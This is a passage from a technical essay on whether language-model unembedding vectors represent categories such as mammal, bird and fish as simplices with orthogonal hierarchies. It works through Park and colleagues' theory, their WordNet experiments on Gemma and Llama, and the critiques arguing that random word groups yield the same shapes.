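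Exact vectors also make free choice possible. Adding a₀ℓ̄₀ + … + aₖ₋₁ℓ̄ₖ₋₁ to the context vector raises the logit of every token of value i by aᵢbᵢ² and leaves the logits of words outside the category unchanged. The coefficients are arbitrary, so the model can produce any distribution that gives every value a positive probability. The condition meant to pick out natural categories therefore holds for every category whose values have exact vectors.

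If dog, sandwich and running each have an exact vector, the three vectors form a triangle, for the same reason as those of mammal, bird and fish. So a triangle by itself isn't evidence that the model represents three things as values of one concept. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also reports simplices for random groups of words. A meaningful category could differ from an arbitrary group in whether its values have good vector representations.

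Not every set of exclusive values can have exact vectors. Linearly independent vectors cannot outnumber the dimensions, so Gemma-2B can have exact vectors for at most 2,048 exclusive values, or 2,049 if the values exhaust the vocabulary. Most of its tokens therefore cannot have an exact vector of their own. The words "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" also cannot each have an exact vector if gender has an exact direction. An exact vector for "king" alone would need a dot product of b² with g(king) − g(queen) and 0 with g(man) − g(woman). These requirements conflict whether the two differences are equal, as in a parallelogram, or only parallel, as the definition of a word-pair direction allows.

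### Dog, eagle and trout

For example, suppose the space has three dimensions, with "dog" at e₁ = (1, 0, 0), "eagle" at e₂ = (0, 1, 0), "trout" at e₃ = (0, 0, 1) and all other words at the origin. The unit vector e₁ has a dot product of 1 with "dog" and 0 with every other word, so b is 1 and the mammal vector is e₁. Likewise, the bird vector is e₂ and the fish vector is e₃. The category {mammal, bird, fish} is the equilateral triangle with these three corners.

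The animal vector must have the same dot product with all three animal tokens, so it points along (1, 1, 1). The unit vector in this direction has a dot product of 1/√3 with each token. Scaling it to length 1/√3 gives (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the centre of the triangle. This vector is perpendicular to the plane of the triangle, since its dot product with e₂ − e₁, for example, is −⅓ + ⅓ = 0.

The table shows the result of adding various vectors to a context vector of zero, which gives all words equal logits. The token probabilities are conditional on the output being one of the three animals. The last column shows how much the odds of an animal over the other words grow.

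| Added vector | "dog" | "eagle" | "trout" | Odds of an animal multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| e₂ − e₁ | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.36 |
| e₂ − (e₁ + e₃)/2 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 1.31 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.40 |

Adding e₂ − e₁, the side from mammal to bird, changes the three logits by −1, +1 and 0. This makes "eagle" more likely, but also changes the odds of "trout" over "dog" from 1 to e, or about 2.7. Adding e₂ − (e₁ + e₃)/2, which points from the midpoint of the opposite side to the bird corner, changes the logits by −½, +1 and −½. This also makes "eagle" more likely, but leaves the odds of "trout" over "dog" at 1.

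In the last column, both moves toward bird make an animal more likely by nearly as much as adding the animal vector does, even though they are perpendicular to it. This happens because, after exponentiation, a logit that rises by 1 gains more than a logit that falls by 1 loses. From a different starting point, the effect can reverse. If "dog" had nearly all the probability among the animals, adding e₂ − e₁ would make an animal less likely. Steering within a category can therefore change the parent's probability even when the vectors are perpendicular. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that such moves preserve concepts subordinate to the category or causally separable from it, and is_animal is neither.

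The barycentric coordinates of a context vector in the triangle are not the probabilities of the three animals. A context vector at the bird corner gives "eagle" a probability of only 0.58 among the three, and it must go about 5.3 times as far in that direction to reach 0.99. Halfway between the mammal and bird corners, the coordinates are (½, ½, 0), but the probabilities are 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23. Context vectors can also lie outside the triangle, anywhere in the space.

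### One point for each value

A category usually has many tokens per value. For this case, Park and colleagues prove a corollary about the subspace spanned by the differences ℓ̄₁ − ℓ̄₀, …, ℓ̄ₖ₋₁ − ℓ̄₀. If the simplex is a triangle, this subspace is the plane through the origin parallel to it. All tokens of one value have the same projection onto the subspace, because the projection depends only on a token's dot products with the differences, and these are equal for all tokens of a value when the representations are exact. Words outside the category project to 0.

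We can see this in the example by adding a fourth dimension and a second mammal, with "dog" at e₁ + e₄ and "cat" at e₁ − e₄. The mammal vector is still e₁. "Dog" and "cat" both project onto the plane of the triangle at (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0). They differ only in the fourth coordinate, so moving within the plane can't change the odds between them. "Eagle" projects to (−⅓, ⅔, −⅓, 0), "trout" to (−⅓, −⅓, ⅔, 0), and "car" to the origin, at the center of these three points.

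We can look for this pattern in a real model, where the tokens of each class should gather at one point and the rest of the vocabulary at another, inside the figure. Park and colleagues describe the classes as gathering at the vertices, which is true in the example once the triangle is shifted to be centred on the origin. In general, the corollary guarantees only that each value has one point, which may not be the projection of the vertex if the feature vectors are not perpendicular to one another.

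### Hierarchies and the lengths of the sides

The same example shows how a hierarchy stacks one simplex on another. The vectors for "dog" and "cat" are e₁ + e₄ and e₁ − e₄, so the category {dog, cat} is a segment with the mammal corner at its midpoint. The segment runs along the fourth dimension, perpendicular to the mammal vector, the animal vector and the whole triangle. Park and colleagues prove in general that, under a causal inner product, ℓ̄_w is perpendicular to ℓ̄_z − ℓ̄_w if z is subordinate to w. The difference represents the contrast between z and the rest of w, and adding ℓ̄_w must not affect that contrast. A poster by Park, Choe and colleagues, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, shows an organism vector, a segment for plant and animal, a tetrahedron for four classes of animal and a triangle for dog, tiger and elephant. Each figure has its own perpendicular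 subspace, an arrangement mathematicians call a direct sum, so together they take 1 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 7 dimensions. *When Language Representations Interact* reports the same arrangement for Germanic languages, where three languages form a triangle and four a tetrahedron, each roughly perpendicular to the direction for the whole family.

Sibling vectors can be perpendicular even though each contains the parent's vector as a component. In the example, e₁ and e₂ both contain the animal vector (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but they are perpendicular because the parts left after subtracting it point partly away from each other. Park and colleagues therefore can't infer from the shared component that the vectors for mammal and bird should have a substantial cosine similarity.

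None of these results fixes the lengths of the sides. Moving "eagle" from e₂ to 3e₂ turns the equilateral triangle into one with sides of about 1.4, 3.2 and 3.2, which is still a simplex. Equal sides need a further assumption or cause. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026), which applies this geometry to images, requires the simplices to be regular. Training a network to sort inputs into classes can also produce simplices through a process called neural collapse, which *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews. In the language data of *When Language Representations Interact*, by contrast, the distances between languages in the same family reflect how similar the languages are.

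If the representations were exact, whitening would determine the lengths of the sides, but those lengths would not depend on similarity in meaning. Suppose two exclusive values cover shares p and q of the vocabulary. In whitened coordinates, the dot product of two unit vectors equals the covariance of the tokens' projections on them, which for exact representations depends only on p and q. For small shares, the two feature vectors are almost perpendicular, and the squared length of the side between them is close to 1/p + 1/q. Two values with 1% of the vocabulary each would be about 14 apart, and shrinking one to 0.25% would increase the distance to about 22. If the sides of a measured simplex follow similarity in meaning, the vectors must differ from the exact representations that the theory assumes.

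## How are the vertices estimated from WordNet, and what did Gemma and Llama show?

Finding vertices in a real model requires a list of words for each attribute. Park and colleagues took theirs from WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English words with the same meaning into synsets and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy from general to specific. For example, mammal.n.01 is the synset for the first noun sense of "mammal". It is below animal.n.01 and above the synsets for particular kinds of mammal.

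### From WordNet entries to sets of tokens

The set Y(w) for a synset w contains the words of all the synsets under it, so "dog" belongs to both Y(mammal) and Y(animal). Park and colleagues added plurals of nouns, other tenses of verbs, and capitalised and lower-case forms. They kept only forms that are single tokens beginning with a space. Gemma's vocabulary can contain a word both with and without a leading space, and the version with the space starts a new word in running text. Requiring the space excludes many word fragments, though a token with a leading space can still be the first piece of a longer word.

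They then dropped every synset with fewer than 50 words. For Gemma-2B, this left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. WordNet has more than 80,000 noun synsets, so only the broad ones remain. The 14 under "animal" include "chordate", "ungulate" and "gallinaceous bird" (chickens, turkeys and their relatives). "Dog" and "tiger" have too few words under them to get their own vectors.

If a synset had only one child, Park and colleagues merged the two. For synsets with several parents, they picked one parent for each comparison between child and parent.

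The result is a large collection of binary features, but the children of a synset don't always form a categorical concept, because they aren't always mutually exclusive. WordNet places "dog" under both "domestic animal" and "chordate", for example, which are both children of "animal". Words with several senses also end up in unrelated sets. "Dog" is in the set for food as well, because WordNet lists it as a word for a frankfurter.

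### Choosing a direction and a length

Let g_w be the whitened unembedding vector of a word drawn at random from Y(w), with mean E(g_w) and covariance matrix Cov(g_w). Park and colleagues estimated the vertex as

u = Cov(g_w)† E(g_w) / ‖Cov(g_w)† E(g_w)‖, ℓ̄_w = (u·E(g_w)) u.

The dagger denotes the pseudo-inverse, which acts like the ordinary inverse but also exists for matrices that map some directions to zero. The unit vector u gives the direction. The length is the average projection of the member words on u, which is the natural estimate of b_w.

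Nava and Wyart, who later reused the estimator, write out the quantity that this direction maximises:

(u·E(g_w))² / (uᵀ Cov(g_w) u).

The numerator is the square of the members' average projection, and the denominator is the variance of their projections. The theory predicts that all members have the same positive projection, so a good direction should make the average large and the variance small. If the ratio is R, the standard deviation of the projections is their average divided by √R.

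For example, if the members' mean in a two-dimensional space is (1, 1), with a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and ¼ along the second, multiplying the mean by the inverse covariance gives (1, 4). This direction gives more weight to the second coordinate, where the members vary less. The ratio is 5 for this direction and 3.2 for the direction of the mean, and the normalised projections have standard deviations of 0.45 and 0.56, respectively.

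This is a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for telling two groups apart. It finds a direction along which the groups' averages are far apart compared with the scatter inside each group. Here the groups are the members and the whole vocabulary. Whitening has already given the vocabulary an average of zero and a variance of one in every direction, so the choice of u depends only on the members' mean and covariance.

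The covariance is hard to estimate because there are so few words. A covariance matrix for Gemma-2B's 2,048 coordinates has about 2.1 million separate entries, and a synset with 50 words leaves only 35 for fitting after Park and colleagues set aside 30%. The vectors of 35 words vary in at most 34 directions, so the sample covariance is exactly zero in the other 2,014 or more, although a larger sample would show variation in at least some of them. Using the pseudo-inverse would make the problem worse, because it ignores these directions completely, along with any part of the words' mean vector that lies in them.

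Park and colleagues therefore used Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which replaces the sample covariance S with the mixture

(1 − δ) S + δ m I,

where I is the identity matrix, m is the average variance per coordinate, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the data. Every direction now has a positive variance. With δ = 1 the formula returns the plain mean E(g_w), and smaller values of δ give the observed scatter more influence. For small synsets δ will usually be large, which fits a remark by Park and colleagues that their estimated vectors are similar to the mean vectors.

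They also tried the plain mean, but preferred the discriminant direction because the projections of both training and held-out words scattered more widely with the mean. They don't mention that random words scatter less with the mean. The normalised standard deviation of random words is one divided by the vector's length, and the mean vector is the longest of the candidates because no other direction gives the members a larger average projection. In the two-dimensional example, the standard deviation is 0.71 for the mean and 0.82 for the discriminant direction.

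Averages also did poorly inside the network. Sakata and colleagues averaged the states of all the children of each parent category in Llama 3.1 8B. The averages identified the right parent 40% of the time, compared with 75% for their own method.

### Testing on held-out words

Training words can't show whether a vector representation exists, because their average normalised projection is 1 by construction. The vector's length is defined as their average projection, so this holds even for words with nothing in common. For example, the average of 35 whitened vectors drawn at random from Gemma-2B's vocabulary has a length of about √(2048/35), or 7.6, and the 35 words have an average normalised projection of 1 onto it. A new word drawn the same way has an average projection of 0.

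Park and colleagues fitted each vector on 70% of a synset's words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. If the feature has a vector representation, the held-out words should also project near 1 and random words near 0. They found this for most of the 593 noun synsets.

They repeated the analysis after shuffling the unembedding vectors among the tokens. Every set kept its size and its overlaps with other sets, but the vectors no longer matched the words' meanings. The held-out words then fell near 0. The estimator alone therefore doesn't produce the result, and the members of a typical synset share something that extends to words outside the training set.

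It is less clear how tightly the words cluster. Park and colleagues drew the standard deviations as error bars on an axis from −1 to 2, and gave numbers only for a steering test on three contrasts. Along a unit vector pointing from plant to animal, the projections of an animal word and a plant word differ by 5.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2, nearly a quarter of that difference. The ratio would probably be higher for held-out words, because they estimated the vectors from the complete word sets.

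In the June 2024 version, the results looked more precise because Park and colleagues, using an 80/20 split, drew error bars of 1.96 standard errors. These bars show the uncertainty of the average rather than the spread of the words, so a large synset could have a tiny bar even if its words were widely scattered. With ten held-out words, the bar extends 0.62 standard deviations to each side, and with a thousand only 0.06. The figure also had no shuffled control, and the ICLR version fixed both problems.

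The 364 verb synsets gave similar results in Gemma-2B, as did nouns in Meta's Llama-3-8B. Llama's vocabulary is about half the size of Gemma's, and only a little over 400 noun synsets reached the 50-word minimum. The similar results from a second company's model are useful evidence, although both models were small even by 2024 standards.

The test is weakened by word sets that contain several forms of the same word. "Dog", "dogs" and "Dogs" have similar vectors, and Park and colleagues don't mention keeping such forms on the same side of the split. A vector fitted on "dog" could score well on "dogs" without capturing anything general about mammals.

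Nava and Wyart largely removed this problem when they repeated the test on Gemma-2B in 2026. They started from 17,566 nouns, matched each to a single token, and kept one suitably unambiguous word per synset, which left 11,735 words. Held-out descendants of a synset still projected more strongly on its vector than random words or words with shuffled vectors did, so repeated word forms can't be the whole explanation.

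### Random words are an easy comparison

In theory, "eagle" should project at 0 on the mammal vector, just as "car" does. But the WordNet test compares members only with random tokens. Gemma's vocabulary is full of word fragments, foreign words and pieces of computer code, and very few random tokens name an animal. A vector that separated animals from everything else would put held-out mammals near 1 and random tokens near 0, even if it didn't separate mammals from birds.

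This is the most important property of the vertices for a polytope, because its sides are the contrasts between siblings. Park and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of noun vectors and found that it follows the WordNet hierarchy, with siblings such as mammal and bird clearly more similar than distant synsets. After shuffling, siblings became nearly perpendicular. They present the similarity as a success, reasoning that mammal and bird share the animal vector as a component.

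In whitened coordinates, a clearly positive cosine between the vectors for two small, exclusive classes is also a sign of imprecision, since the exact vectors would be almost perpendicular. If we approximate each estimated vector by its class mean, and the bird and mammal vectors are equally long, the average normalised projection of birds on the mammal vector equals the cosine between the two vectors. A cosine of 0.4 would therefore put the average bird at 0.4 on the mammal vector, where the theory predicts 0. The vertices could still form a simplex, but they would identify their own classes less cleanly than the test with random words suggests.

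### The pictures of mammals, birds and fish

Park and colleagues' evidence for the polytopes themselves is two three-dimensional plots of Gemma-2B. For these, they asked ChatGPT-4 for lists of animal and plant words and checked them by hand. They didn't use WordNet because its divisions of the animal kingdom are unintuitive. It has "aquatic vertebrate" and "invertebrate" where most people would say "fish" or "insect". They divided the animals into mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects, and added plurals and capitalised forms as before.

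One plot shows the three-dimensional space spanned by the vectors for mammal, bird and fish. These vectors are the corners of a triangle, and an arrow shows the projection of the animal vector, which is roughly perpendicular to the triangle. The other plot adds reptile and shows the space spanned by the differences between the mammal vector and each of the other three. In this space, the four classes form a tetrahedron. Both plots show the whole vocabulary as a grey cloud, with the words of each class in colour, scattered around their vertex.

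The triangle and the tetrahedron are uninformative in themselves, because three vectors estimated from noisy data almost never fall on one line, and four almost never fall in one plane.

The positions of the coloured words are more informative, since a word far from its own vertex or close to another would count against the theory. But Park and colleagues fitted the vectors on the complete lists and then plotted the same words, so each class's average normalised projection on its own vector had to be 1, as it is for the training words even after shuffling. The plots would be much stronger evidence if they showed only held-out words.

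They also cover only four classes, whose members are easy to list. A test across WordNet is not hard to design. For a set of exclusive siblings such as mammal, bird, reptile and aquatic vertebrate, one could estimate the vertices from 70% of the words, project the other 30% onto the space of the polytope, and count how many fall nearest to the vertex for their own class. Neither the June 2024 version nor the ICLR paper reports such a score. In their conference talk, Park and colleagues again illustrated the polytopes with a plot of Gemma-2B. The result they described as a validation on the full WordNet hierarchy was about orthogonality.

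That result concerns the predicted right angle between a parent's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors. The cosine between the two was close to 0 for nouns and verbs in Gemma-2B and for nouns in Llama-3-8B. It was far from 0 when Park and colleagues replaced the parent with a random synset, or when they centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them. Two critiques, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* and *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, dispute how much such orthogonality proves. The orthogonality describes how a polytope is placed relative to its parent's vector, not the polytope's shape. The four animal classes could form a square in one plane, and all of these cosines could still be 0.

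### Later replications

Nava and Wyart's rerun on Gemma-2B also reproduced the orthogonality between parents and children, again approximately. They obtained a similar but more scattered pattern from artificial word vectors built only from a model of how often words occur near each other.

The closest thing to a replication for polytopes is *When Language Representations Interact*, which examines languages in Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-4B. It shows triangles and tetrahedra of Germanic languages, and two-dimensional plots of the Romance languages in which each language forms a visible cluster. Its evidence for the shapes is also visual, but comes from different concepts and newer models.

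Sakata and colleagues tested the hierarchy inside four models with up to 14 billion parameters, using a stricter test than a random split of words. For places, they fitted their maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa. The correct parent ranked first 74–84% of the time across models, but less than 2% of the time when they shuffled the parent labels of the test examples. This supports the idea that models encode categories linearly and in a way that generalises, though the unit-length directions in this study can't serve as vertices.

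*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) reports the least favourable result. It applies Park and colleagues' estimator to internal activations instead of unembedding vectors, using two reasoning models, R1-Qwen-7B and R1-Qwen-32B, and texts about 32 mathematical structures. It tests 120 pairs in which one structure is an ancestor of the other. The cosine between the parent's vector and the difference between child and parent should be 0, but it was between −0.67 and −0.68. When a random, unrelated concept replaced the parent, the cosine was −0.70.

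If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of ρ, the cosine between the first vector and the second minus the first is −√((1 − ρ)/2), which is −0.71 when the vectors are perpendicular. A value of −0.67 corresponds to a ρ of only about 0.1. In these activations, the vector for a mathematical structure was therefore nearly perpendicular to the vector for its parent, whereas the theory requires the child's vector to contain the whole of the parent's. The result shows that the geometry found in unembedding vectors need not carry over to other parts of a network. It doesn't contradict the measurements on those vectors, because the softmax argument applies only to the final layer.

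## Do meaningless groups of words form simplices too?

Meaningless groups of words also form simplices. Satvik Golechha and four co-authors ran Park and colleagues' published code, with the same settings, on lists of unrelated words and got triangles and tetrahedra much like those for mammals, birds and fish. An early version of the result appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2024. The full version is a blog post for ICLR 2025, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, whose abstract calls the orthogonality and polytope results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

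In a talk at an ICML workshop in July 2024, Park and colleagues presented the simplices as one of two main results and put them on the first line of the summary. The paper won the workshop's best paper award.

### Nonsense categories and untrained vectors

The critics asked ChatGPT for five categories of about a hundred objects each, in which the objects were unrelated to each other and to the category's name. They estimated a vector for each category in Gemma-2B and plotted the words in the space of these vectors, as Park and colleagues had done for animals. The words gathered around the corners of a simplex. They also repeated the test with the real lists of animals but replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random numbers, as in a model before training, so the vectors contained nothing learned from text. The animal classes again formed polytopes.

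Random vectors form tidy clusters because of how they are estimated. As in the example of 35 random vectors, the words used to estimate a group's vector have an average normalised projection of 1 on it, and other words average 0.

For n random words and d coordinates, the standard deviation is about √(n/d) in both cases. For 100 words and Gemma-2B's 2,048 coordinates, that is 0.22, so a group of random words is about 4.5 standard deviations from the rest of the vocabulary. With 25 words, the distance is nine standard deviations. Plotting the same words that were used to compute the vertices will therefore show clear clusters whether or not the words have anything in common, and smaller groups will look more clearly separated.

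### Which geometric fact produces the simplices?

The critics' theoretical argument combines several facts about high-dimensional spaces, and only one of them explains the simplices.

Points chosen at random are almost always affinely independent. Four random points fail to form a tetrahedron only if the fourth lies exactly in the plane through the other three, and a plane has zero volume in a space of three or more dimensions. The same reasoning applies to each added point until the flat space through the existing points fills the whole space. In 2,048 dimensions, up to 2,049 random points therefore form a simplex with probability one, and any category that someone would want to plot has fewer words than that.

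In the critics' version of this argument, a new random vector almost never falls inside the convex hull of the existing ones, so concepts should form polytopes by default. This is enough to make every vector a corner, but not to guarantee a simplex, since each corner of a square also lies outside the hull of the other three. Their conclusion still holds for simplices because the flat space through the existing points also has zero volume, so a new random vector almost never falls in it either. The hull argument is more relevant to whether the vector for one concept falls inside the polytope of another. By a theorem that the critics cite, it would take more than 2^1000 random points in 2,048 dimensions before one was likely to fall inside the hull of the others. Meaning is therefore not needed to explain why Gemma's polytopes don't contain unrelated concepts.

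The critics also rely on random vectors being nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. The squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to one, so in n dimensions each averages 1/n. The cosine between two random unit vectors therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√n. For n = 2,048, the standard deviation is 0.022, or about 1.3 degrees from a right angle.

Vectors don't need to be perpendicular to form a simplex. Three vectors ten degrees apart are the corners of a triangle, as long as those corners don't lie on one line. But being nearly perpendicular does affect the triangle's proportions. When the vertex vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the corners are all the same distance apart, so random groups with the same number of words form an almost regular simplex. Equal sides are therefore no better evidence of a meaningful category than the simplex itself.

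### Bleggs and rubes

The critics illustrate the problem with a made-up language of six tokens, a to f, in a six-dimensional space. They argue that whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular when there are no more tokens than dimensions, and we can take each vector to have length one. They then group the tokens using meaningless words. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and d, e and f "rubes", and divide the bleggs into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c).

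Park and colleagues' theorem requires the vector for blegg to be perpendicular to the difference between lant and blegg. The critics use a + b + c as the vector for blegg, which fails this requirement:

(a + b + c)·(a − (a + b + c)) = −(a + b + c)·(b + c) = −2.

The direction is right, but the length is wrong. As for the animal vector in the example of "dog", "eagle" and "trout", the length should be 1/√3, which gives (a + b + c)/3. Now

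(a + b + c)/3 · (a − (a + b + c)/3) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The theorem's other relations hold in either case. The blegg vector is perpendicular to lant − nant, for example, whatever its length.

With this correction, the critics' point still holds. Lant, nant and blip form the same figure as those three animals, an equilateral triangle with the parent's vector at its centre. Calling a, d and e the bleggs would have worked just as well. When a space has enough dimensions for all the token vectors to be perpendicular, every consistent scheme of categories satisfies the theory exactly, so we can't use the geometry to tell a natural scheme from an arbitrary one.

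(The example has another small flaw, because Park and colleagues' whitening also subtracts the average vector. Six centred vectors add up to zero, so they can't all be perpendicular. They form a regular simplex with cosines of −1/5 instead. The right angle between (a + b + c)/3 and the lant vector minus it survives this change.)

Gemma-2B has about 125 tokens for every dimension, so its token vectors can't all be perpendicular. The critics expect the relations to hold approximately anyway, with errors of order 1/√n, which is reasonable for unrelated tokens. We need the controls to tell whether this explains the measurements on real words.

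### Park's reply and the second version

Kiho Park answered the critics on LessWrong and agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, but disputed one of the critics' examples. The critics had plotted emotion words and argued that the vector for sadness was perpendicular to the difference between sadness and joy. They found this troubling because joy and sadness are opposites, so their vectors should point in roughly opposite directions.

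Park noticed that the plot used the vectors for sadness and for emotions in general, but no estimate of a joy vector. Park estimated vectors for sadness and joy from the critics' word lists and found a cosine of 0.2246 between them, and 0.6818 between sadness and sadness minus joy. The sadness and joy vectors are therefore neither perpendicular nor opposite. Their cosine is ten times the typical value for random vectors, and its positive sign suggests that they share something, presumably being emotions.

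The theory also allows steering in both directions, which the critics worried would be impossible if opposites don't have opposite vectors. It represents the contrast between joy and sadness by the difference between their vectors, which can be either added or subtracted.

In October 2024, Park and colleagues posted a second version of their paper with the new controls. In this version, they moved the simplex claim, which had been a numbered theorem on their July poster, to an appendix. They also moved the plots of the triangle and tetrahedron to an appendix.

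In the reply, Park stresses the magnitude of the vectors and doesn't argue that the simplex itself is evidence of anything, which fits this change of emphasis. The bleggs show why magnitude matters, since the relation between parent and child fails if the parent's vector has the wrong length. But bleggs also have a vector of the correct length, so a correct length doesn't show that a category is meaningful. The new controls concerned the vectors for single features and the right angles between parents and children, not the polytope plots.

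### Overlapping word lists produce right angles

The shuffled control is the most revealing. Park pointed out that it amounts to testing random concepts, such as a child category {dog, sandwich, running} with the parent {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}.

When Park and colleagues estimated the vectors from all the words, the right angle between the parent's vector and the difference between child and parent appeared in the shuffled data as well. They explain this in an appendix. Suppose that a child category has A words and its parent has N, including all A of the child's, and represent each category by its mean vector. If the word vectors are random, they are nearly perpendicular, with squared lengths of about d. The dot product of the two means then comes only from the A words that they share:

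v_child·v_parent = A × d / (A × N) = d/N.

The squared length of the parent's mean is N × d / N², which is also d/N. It therefore equals v_parent·v_child, so v_parent·(v_child − v_parent) = 0. For the lists of three and six words above, both quantities are about 341 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions.

Some of the right angles would appear even if the vectors were not random. If the children of a category don't overlap and together contain all its words, the parent's mean is the average of the children's means, weighted by their numbers of words. The dot products of the parent's mean with the differences between child and parent must then average exactly zero with the same weights, whatever the vectors are. The only open question is how far each child's dot product is from zero.

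To remove the effect of overlapping lists, Park and colleagues estimated each synset's vector from a separate random sample of 70% of its words, so a child's sample no longer had to be part of its parent's. The cosine stayed near 0 with the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones. They point out that −0.2 is substantial in so many dimensions and conclude that the right angles reflect meaning.

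Their conclusion is reasonable, but the −0.2 has a simple explanation. In the shuffled data, the dot product between the two estimated means is still about d/N on average, but the squared length of the parent's estimated mean rises to d/(0.7N), because an average of fewer random vectors is longer. This mismatch makes the cosine negative. The formula gives −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.16 if it has a quarter.

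Real vectors can avoid this mismatch if a parent's words share a large component. That component is the same in every sample, so the extra length from random scatter matters less. The control with separate samples therefore tests whether a vector estimated from some of a category's words also fits its other words. If it does, that is good evidence that the category is more than a list, although the right angle itself adds little to that evidence.

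### What a random parent can show

When Park and colleagues used random parents, they found cosines far from 0. They took this as evidence that the right angles weren't merely a by-product of high dimensions.

Lee and colleagues object in their survey that this result is nearly automatic. If v_child and v_random are unrelated, their dot product is about 0, so

v_random·(v_child − v_random) ≈ −‖v_random‖².

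This can't be zero, because the random parent's vector has nonzero length. The cosine is again about −0.71 when the two vectors are equally long, and about −0.45 when the child's vector is twice as long. The random parents therefore fail the test because unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, the same property the critics cited.

The baseline still rules out that any two vectors would pass the test, and it implies that a child's vector contains something close to its true parent's vector. But shared words are enough to produce this, as the shuffled data show. Nava and Wyart found the same contrast between true and shuffled parents in their artificial word vectors, which were made without a language model.

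### Does whitening create the pattern?

The remaining objection is that whitening makes "almost everything almost orthogonal", a claim from a conference slide for *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*.

Of all coordinates with the same total variance, whitened ones give the smallest average squared dot product between token vectors. This average, taken over all pairs, equals the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix. Whitening makes that matrix the identity, so the sum is d, the number of dimensions. A typical dot product is therefore √d. The average squared length of a token vector is d, so the typical dot product is 1/√d, or 0.022, of the typical squared length. This would be true of any vocabulary of vectors, including random ones, so finding that two concepts are roughly perpendicular after whitening is weak evidence that they can vary independently.

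The definition of a causal inner product doesn't help here, because it allows any number of right angles between concepts that are not causally separable. The critics are right about this, but their extreme example, an inner product that makes every pair of different vectors perpendicular, can't exist, because a nonzero vector can't be perpendicular to twice itself.

But the calculation gives an average over about 33 billion pairs of tokens, so related words can still have large cosines. Sibling synsets in Gemma-2B did, and shuffling the vectors removed the effect. Shuffling doesn't change the set of vectors or its covariance matrix, so whitening is the same transformation in both cases and can't explain the difference.

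The right angles disappear when the vectors are only centred, but this result is harder to interpret. Park and colleagues see it as support for the causal inner product, while the critics could equally say it confirms their suspicion that whitening creates the right angles. The estimator complicates this further, because Park and colleagues use a discriminant direction instead of a plain mean. With plain means, the inner products between the parent and the child-minus-parent differences must average zero in any coordinates. The failure without whitening must therefore come either from differences among the children or from the estimator, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations from the choice of inner product.

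Nava and Wyart used a different measurement that avoids the problem. They took small trees of 15 words from WordNet, such as "organism" with two branches that each split twice more. They computed the table of dot products between the 15 vectors and extracted its leading eigenvectors, the patterns that account for most of the variation. Their theory predicts that the leading patterns should separate the broad branches of the tree before the fine ones. They measured how closely the span of the first k patterns matched this prediction, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Gemma-2B's vectors matched it substantially better than the same vectors with shuffled labels. They report similar conclusions with and without whitening, so whitening can't be the source of that structure.

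There is also evidence that whitening makes meaningful structure easier to find. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2-2B, a later model of similar size. This kind of network learns to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. In this variant, each general feature has its own set of more specific ones, following Park and colleagues' picture of a parent vector with a polytope of children.

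Muchane and colleagues discarded rare and meaningless tokens, which left about 186,000, and trained the network with 2,048 general features, each with 32 specific ones. When they whitened the vectors, the word "Queen" activated features for kings, women and words beginning with "qu". Without whitening, the features were completely different, and the researchers could see no coherent meaning in them.

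A likely reason is that the network learns by minimising squared errors. In the original coordinates, a few directions with large variance dominate the error, and whitening gives every direction equal weight. The comparison is only qualitative and uses examples that the researchers selected. Those researchers include Park and Veitch, who co-wrote the original theory. The comparison suggests that whitening helps find features, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that whitening destroys meaningful relations, but it doesn't show that right angles between those features are informative.

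### How to tell a real category from a nonsense one

Meaningless groups of words form simplices, clusters and even right angles, so a real category must differ from them in some way that these pictures don't show. The table compares the expected normalised projections for a group of 100 random vectors in 2,048 dimensions with Park and colleagues' results for most noun synsets in Gemma-2B.

| Words projected on the group's vector | Random group | Most WordNet noun synsets |
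|---|---|---|
| Words used to estimate the vector | 1 | 1 |
| Other words from the same list | 0 | near 1 |
| Random words | 0 | near 0 |

Only the middle row differs. The shuffled version of the WordNet test in effect tests hundreds of nonsense categories of realistic sizes, and their held-out words fell near 0. The critics' plots omit this row, and so do the original plots of mammals, birds and fish.

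A reader of the critique suspected that ChatGPT's "random" objects might not be random enough, and repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. These also formed simplices, but their vertices were closer to the centre than those of the animal classes.

This is what we should expect. The mean of n random vectors has a length of about √(d/n), so it shrinks toward the origin as the group grows. For 100 tokens it is about 4.5, and for 400 about 2.3. The mean of a real category shrinks only until it reaches the component that the words share. If the words of a category scatter around their mean about as widely as the whole vocabulary does, the squared length of the estimated mean is about ‖μ‖² + d/n, where μ is the shared component. A held-out word then has an average normalised projection of

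‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + d/n).

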